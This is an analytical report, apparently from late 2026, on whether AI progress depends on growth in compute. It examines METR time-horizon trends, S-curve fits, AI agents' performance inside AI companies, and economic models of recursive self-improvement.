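### Do better algorithms depend on more compute?

Developers could respond to a shortage of compute by finding better algorithms. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute a language model needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

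The researchers removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together made training 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. After including other improvements from the literature, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

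The largest efficiency gains grew with the amount of compute used. Most language models before 2017 used a design called the LSTM, which the transformer has since replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The change to transformers accounts for 352-fold and Chinchilla scaling for another 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

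Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from developers using the same algorithms with more compute. If compute stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had found little sign that better algorithms change how quickly loss falls with scale. The new experiments are more direct evidence, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation.

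An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this dependence as:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 has no further effect until developers have more compute.

The appendix offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have focused on algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute. Past data cannot show how well they would succeed, because compute grew throughout the period.

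The disagreement makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose investment stops growing and compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still triples every year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, as in Whitfill's model with λ/β at 0.95, effective compute eventually grows only about 2.2-fold a year.

Existing AI abilities could become much cheaper to use even if the best models improved slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment didn't grow. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. Many more people could then use these abilities.

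### Legal limits and investor confidence

Governments and investors would affect AI progress largely through compute, data and money. A government could restrict chip exports, refuse permits for data centres or limit the size of training runs. Investors could demand higher interest or stop lending.

The effect of a restriction depends on whether it changes the level of compute or its growth rate. If a financial crisis halved the amount of new compute but growth then resumed at 2.5-fold a year, the crisis would delay compute growth by about nine months. A permanent legal cap on training runs would be more serious, because developers could improve their models only through better algorithms, better data or more compute after training. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cap would also limit gains from algorithms.

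Financing for Anthropic's computing systems gives a rough idea of how lenders' confidence affects the cost of borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion for systems that Anthropic will lease. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. If the $24 billion of debt at 5.75% paid the higher rate, interest would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates, because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment. A more general loss of confidence could make such loans unavailable at any reasonable interest rate.

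### Can AI pay for its own compute?

Developers can use revenue from better AI to buy more compute, which lets them build still better AI. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, up from roughly $9 billion at the start of the year. Before this jump, lenders had already agreed to much of the financing for its new computing systems and data centres. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading developers.

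This is another feedback loop, and the growth equation applies to it. Suppose that capability is proportional to compute to the power a, revenue is proportional to capability to the power v, and developers spend a fixed share of revenue on new chips at constant prices. Then:

rate of increase in compute = constant × compute^(a × v)

The feedback exponent r is a × v. If a is 0.5 and revenue is proportional to capability, r is 0.5, so each doubling of compute takes longer than the one before. The loop keeps compute growing exponentially only if doubling compute at least doubles revenue, or if cheaper chips make up the difference.

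Revenue has recently grown faster than that. The IEA reports that revenue at the major model providers rose fivefold in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures imply an r of about 1.5. But better algorithms also contributed to revenue, and one year of rapid adoption is weak evidence about later years.

Serving customers also takes compute away from research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of highest customer demand. Cheaper computing has not eased this competition for compute, because usage has grown faster than costs have fallen.

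The size of the economy also eventually limits the loop. If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold every year from its May 2026 level, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in just over three years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even without that boost, it sees no reason to expect a sudden stop in 2029, since companies could add chips for years on a flat budget and keep doing research with the compute they had.

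## Do measurements of AI show a slowdown?

The main measures of AI capability showed no slowdown up to November 2026, and several showed progress speeding up. The strongest counterevidence comes from inside AI companies, where agents reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's larger task suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old suite. The new suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

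The table shows 50% time horizons in minutes. A dash means that METR's January comparison has no figure.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
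| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (later 293) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |

On the newer suite, the horizon doubled about four times in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or once every 5.7 months. It then doubled about three and a half times in the year to Opus 4.6, or about once every three months. The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found makes this acceleration more impressive, because on that scale the horizon should have risen quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards.

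By then the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that results for the newest models had also become more sensitive to the details of the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but made less difference to those of older ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

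In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of task lengths by adding longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new suite are estimates.

A rough comparison of two models gives a slower pace. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 by November, or 1.7 doublings in about nine months. But the two figures come from different suites, Astra may not be the best model METR tested, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from no doublings to three. The data are noisy enough that a change of pace during 2026 could easily go unnoticed.

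The doubling time is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change how long horizons take to double.

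If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The true horizon would then have grown faster than METR estimated.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The strongest statistical case for a slowdown comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve:

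time horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a × release date + b)))

The fitted S-curve uses the values of the ceiling, a and b that minimize the squared errors. Its growth is fastest on 6 June 2025, the inflection point, and slows afterwards. Its average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

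#### The ceiling it implies

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI released o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, seven weeks before that date, and xAI released Grok 4, with a horizon of 109 minutes, about five weeks after it. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling, putting Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same suite. That result alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence against the ceiling. Its horizon of 12 hours was more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval was above it.

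Even allowing for the change of task suite, the curve's ceiling is too low. GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on the newer tasks, one of the largest increases. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5.2 hours, still just below the lower end of the range for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about twelve times the original ceiling.

#### Minutes or logarithms

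The S-curve fitted so well partly because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 20 seconds for a model whose true horizon is 2 seconds. The prediction is ten times too high, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, and its square is 0.09. If another curve is off by 10% for a model with a horizon of 173 minutes, the squared error is about 300. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, even though the data go back several years.

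METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model, and the fit isn't meant to minimize the error in minutes. An average squared error of 340 across 15 models totals about 5,100, which a 71-minute miss on a single model could produce. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than METR's line.

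Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that passes within about 5 minutes of such estimates fits their noise as well as the trend.

#### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why progress might slow. In their second model, the time horizon is a product of two abilities:

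time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. On this account, each ability follows its own S-curve, and base ability had already begun to level off while reasoning kept overall progress looking exponential.

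The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The average squared error is 204 when both abilities follow S-curves, compared with 2,875 when both grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Its percentage growth rate falls each time one of the curves levels off, and it plateaus after the last inflection point.

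The proof assumes a fixed number of technologies. If researchers keep finding new ones, there is no last inflection point. Ge and colleagues accept this and interpret METR's trend as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

Opus 4.6 does not refute this second model, which allows rapid growth until mid-2026. But after June 2026, reasoning ability in the model can at most double, and base ability should already be well past its inflection point. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would complete that one doubling by late September. If the horizon is still doubling at that pace in 2027, the model can fit the data only with a third technology added. That would make it hard to test, unless its supporters say in advance what counts as a new technology.

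#### Could the inflection still be ahead?

METR's data rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours but not a much higher one. Suppose the ceiling is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. When the horizon reaches 40 hours, it would be at 2% of the ceiling, and its percentage growth rate would still be 98% of the initial rate. That 2% drop would be too small to detect, because METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Yet with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the inflection point would be only about 20 months away.

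METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves. As long as growth looks exponential, small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. For example, a fit in the blog *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) put the ceiling at about 17 days, using METR's data of 20 February 2026, which included Opus 4.6. This is at least forty times the ceiling implied by the fit of Ge and colleagues, whose paper was then less than two weeks old.

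### Other measures of capability

Epoch AI compares the ECI with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A slowdown would mean smaller yearly gains on either scale. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a little under 14 months earlier, so the gain was about 18 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, this pace implies a doubling about every three and a half months, close to METR's recent figures.

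METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that a version of the index for Anthropic's models rose even faster. But the graph has few points, so several different trends can fit it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different trend lines. One that fitted well jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. If that reading is right, part of the recent gain happened only once, and a forecast based on the average pace would be too high.

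UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend predicted. AISI's tasks are separate from METR's, so the acceleration is less likely to be a quirk of one set of tasks. But cybersecurity is close to programming and shares its advantage that a computer can usually check whether an attempt has worked.

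#### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions or to reason. Loss measures prediction directly, so it doesn't depend on human completion times or on a choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's record of how well its models predicted unseen text from its own code.

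METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest that, with steady exponential growth in compute, the yearly drop in loss should instead shrink as loss approaches its floor.

Faster growth in compute, better algorithms or better training data could explain part of the change. The result is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' claim that base ability has levelled off because larger training runs cost too much. But the result isn't a direct measure of what models can do, and it covers only one company's models on one kind of text.

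### AI agents at work inside AI companies

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on less tidy work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

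In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the longest tasks that agents complete with 80% reliability: about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compared such figures with horizons estimated from ECI scores and with *AI 2027*, a 2025 AI Futures Project scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply.

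| Forecast or estimate of the 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the ECI score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares a model's performance at work with the same model's benchmark results. The last row compares the companies' figures with those of the best models anywhere, so it also includes differences between models.

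#### Three objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Naam's ratios rely on converting ECI scores into time horizons, but METR's direct measurements lead to a similar gap. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a horizon of 40 hours at 50% means about 7 hours at 80%, which is 27 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

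Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing comparable figures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the ECI, so Anthropic may have a lead that the index doesn't show. But no model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

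The third objection, which could make a large difference, is that researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could complete, for instance because an idea doesn't work or a file is missing. METR, by contrast, tries to remove tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

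The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem, and the gap is smaller there. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, so their 50% horizon is roughly two to three hours. A working week is 13 to 20 times as long. Some of the remaining gap exists because METR times outsiders, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and projects.

#### Is progress at work slower too?

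A large gap between horizons in benchmarks and at work is weak evidence of a slowdown, because if agents at work could always handle tasks a thirtieth as long as those in benchmarks, both horizons would double equally often. Naam also claims that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability rose much more slowly than expected from the METR trend or *AI 2027*, and according to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

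OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest faster progress. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a rise in success from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means the horizon grew about 3.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every four months. That is nearly as fast as METR's trend. Both calculations can be correct if agents got better at attempting long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A fixed share of impossible or badly specified tasks would have that effect. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers are likely to give harder work to agents they trust more.

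Models are further behind on work that calls for judgment, and there are too few measurements to establish a trend. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations for METR, though its designs were still not good enough to use. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. This suggests improvement, but two verbal grades cannot show whether progress is linear or exponential.

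### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 were too high. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisited arguments for very rapid gains, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but without the large jumps some had expected from bigger training runs. Models passed 8 hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

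*AI 2027* missed by more. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that it predicted a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Even at 50% reliability, Opus 4.5 reached only about five hours by the end of the year. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. The best actual score was about 75%, a rise of roughly half the predicted amount.

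*AI 2027* was still ahead of the benchmarks in autumn 2026, but by less than one might infer from Naam's largest ratios. The scenario's horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure, while the estimate from the ECI was 33 times that figure, so the scenario was about 3.4 times too high on benchmark tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, this puts the benchmarks about six months behind the scenario.

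Forecasters who expected the long-run trend to continue then proved too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The seven-month trend would have led to somewhat less than 20 hours. By March she already considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is close to 40 hours, about one doubling above the seven-month trend.

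The best-known forecasts of a plateau have done worse than the exponential ones. Ge and colleagues recall that, before reasoning models arrived, many researchers thought AI was levelling off. Their own S-curve put the ceiling at a level that AI passed within months. However, the exponential forecasts concern tasks that a computer can check, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts for work that requires judgment.

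The next year should provide a better test. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month of work is about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon. AI would reach that level around the middle of 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

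## Does AI research by AI keep progress accelerating?

AI research is the best test of whether inventions speed up further invention, because AI is an invention that can do research. By late 2026, AI was clearly speeding up the development of better AI. Most estimates suggest that this feedback is still too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. However, the estimates are rough, and the feedback is getting stronger.

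The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors model the feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when AI produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stop growing. Even with full automation, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Good, by contrast, thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

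### How the feedback loop works

The loop has three links:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable with the same computing power.
- More capable AI adds to the total research effort, which also includes human researchers and experiments.
- More research effort leads to better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The output of each link is the input to the next, so the strength of the whole loop is the product of the three elasticities. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, that each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research effort, and that each 1% of effort eventually improves algorithms by 0.8%. An initial 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.8% improvement (2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8). The next rounds add 0.64%, 0.51% and so on, for a total of about 5%, including the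 initial 1%.

If the product were exactly 1, each improvement would lead to another of the same size. Above 1, each would lead to a larger one. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

capability's response to algorithms × research effort's response to capability × return to research > 1

The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If outside inputs stay constant, the feedback exponent r is above 1 when the product is above 1, and below 1 when the product is below 1.

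### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the three links. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which puts the return to research at about 1. The estimate for the link from algorithms to capability uses Epoch AI's data on the ECI and training compute. If better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

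There is almost no direct evidence on how much research productivity rises as AI becomes more capable, so the economists calculated how large the effect would have to be to keep progress accelerating. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

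They then compared this threshold with the record since coding agents arrived. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. To average 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

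These figures give the loop a strength of about 0.56. If researchers doubled algorithmic efficiency, the extra research made possible by better AI would eventually raise efficiency by another 48%, then 25%, then 13%, and so on. The total gain would level off at nearly fivefold.

### How reliable are these numbers?

In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on the inputs:

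| Assumption | Productivity gain per ECI point | Gain needed | Strength of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

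The amount of code engineers produce is not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) shows that AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while other work held researchers back, or it may have sped up coding much less while the extra code was very valuable.

The third row of the table accounts for the compute that research also needs. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%.

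The last row uses a recent estimate of algorithmic progress that covers all stages of training. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples every year, the loop is already above the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If more effort is producing the same progress, the return to research would be lower than the row implies.

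In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the same model but is more sceptical, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts the loop's current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the third row of the table. Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology.

#### Is the feedback getting stronger?

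The gain per ECI point may have risen recently even if it averages 9%. For example, if productivity doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the gain per point rose from about 7% to 12%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

METR's respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But they expected this to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller rise than in the previous year. The survey is good evidence that AI has become more useful, but it gives little reason to expect the yearly gains to keep growing.

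### Could software improve fast enough on its own?

Even if AI could do all the research, a company would still have a limited number of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that better software alone could keep progress accelerating. They expect companies to run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones once AI can replace human researchers. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the return to research is above 1.

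They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between about eight months for training efficiency, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and about four months for running costs, which also reflect cheaper hardware. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, so if research effort doubles every year, the return is 2. If effort triples, the return is about 1.3, and if it quadruples, the return is 1.

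Eth and Davidson conclude that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so the return to research effort is probably above 1. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers, and companies also gave those researchers far more compute. If some past progress came from the extra compute, the return to adding researchers alone is lower than it appears.

#### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

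Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour can replace experimental compute. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change.

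Their two models produce opposite results. In the simpler one, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that if the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. That would make labour and compute good substitutes, so a large workforce of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

The other model counts experiments nearly as large as the training runs for leading AI models. These experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow, even when each unit of compute gets cheaper. The estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. Software progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved, which Whitfill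 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which model is right because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the real fraction changed, that could distort both results, especially the one based on large experiments, but a constant fraction other than a third would not matter.

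AI could also reduce the compute needed to test each idea. If researchers can reliably predict from a small experiment what would happen with 1,000 times as much compute, they need only a thousandth of the compute to test an idea. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI kept getting better at such predictions, it could partly make up for a shortage of chips, even if adding more researchers of human ability could not.

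### Does automating tasks automate research?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating individual tasks does not automate the whole process they belong to. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The time those decisions take would then limit how fast research could go.

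One of Anthropic's two replies to this kind of objection is that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress in between comes from routine work. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is good at such work, so each researcher can direct much more of it. This is a strong argument for a large speed-up, but not for a self-sustaining one. If choosing a direction took 5% of the original working time and humans still had to do it, research could become at most 20 times faster.

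The other reply is that AI may acquire judgment as it has acquired other abilities. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from five months later, 64% of the time.

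Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made poor decisions, so these results do not show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although an AI judged the results.

In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Narayanan's argument is about the part of research that includes choosing problems and checking whether results matter in practice.

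### Growth spurts

A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where testing an idea takes a lot of resources, such as designing a new kind of model.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them:

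1 / total efficiency = 0.5 + 0.5 / efficiency of the improved process

Making that process ten times more efficient raises total efficiency by 82%, and making it 100 times more efficient raises the total by 98%. Improving that process alone can never more than double total efficiency, so progress stalls unless AI also starts to help with the other process. A growth spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

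One of Anthropic's tests shows how large such gains can be. The company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A burst of progress would be most likely on a task like this, which has a fixed goal and a result that a computer can check.

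Acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, which would speed up the loop, without becoming equally good at work whose results are hard to check. Mathematics and programming could then advance rapidly while much of the economy changed more slowly. The economists note that such progress could still spread if, for example, AI discovered a way to learn from far less data.

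### Several weak loops can make a strong one

The revenue AI brings in also helps pay for its improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general method for combining such feedback loops. The method records how strongly each input affects the growth of every other input and reduces these effects to a single number. Growth accelerates on its own if that number is above 1, even if every separate loop is below 1.

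Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI. If the loop from algorithms to better algorithms has a strength of 0.56, the loops through money have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The loop through training compute would contribute that much by itself if one more ECI point let a company buy about 7% more compute. ECI scores rose by roughly 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that pace, compute purchases would more than triple each year. AI companies' revenue has been growing at a similar rate.

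This does not mean that the combined loop has reached the threshold. Part of the revenue growth comes from more people using existing abilities, and companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money. One company can also buy more chips more easily than the whole industry can, because prices rise when everyone tries to buy more at once.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

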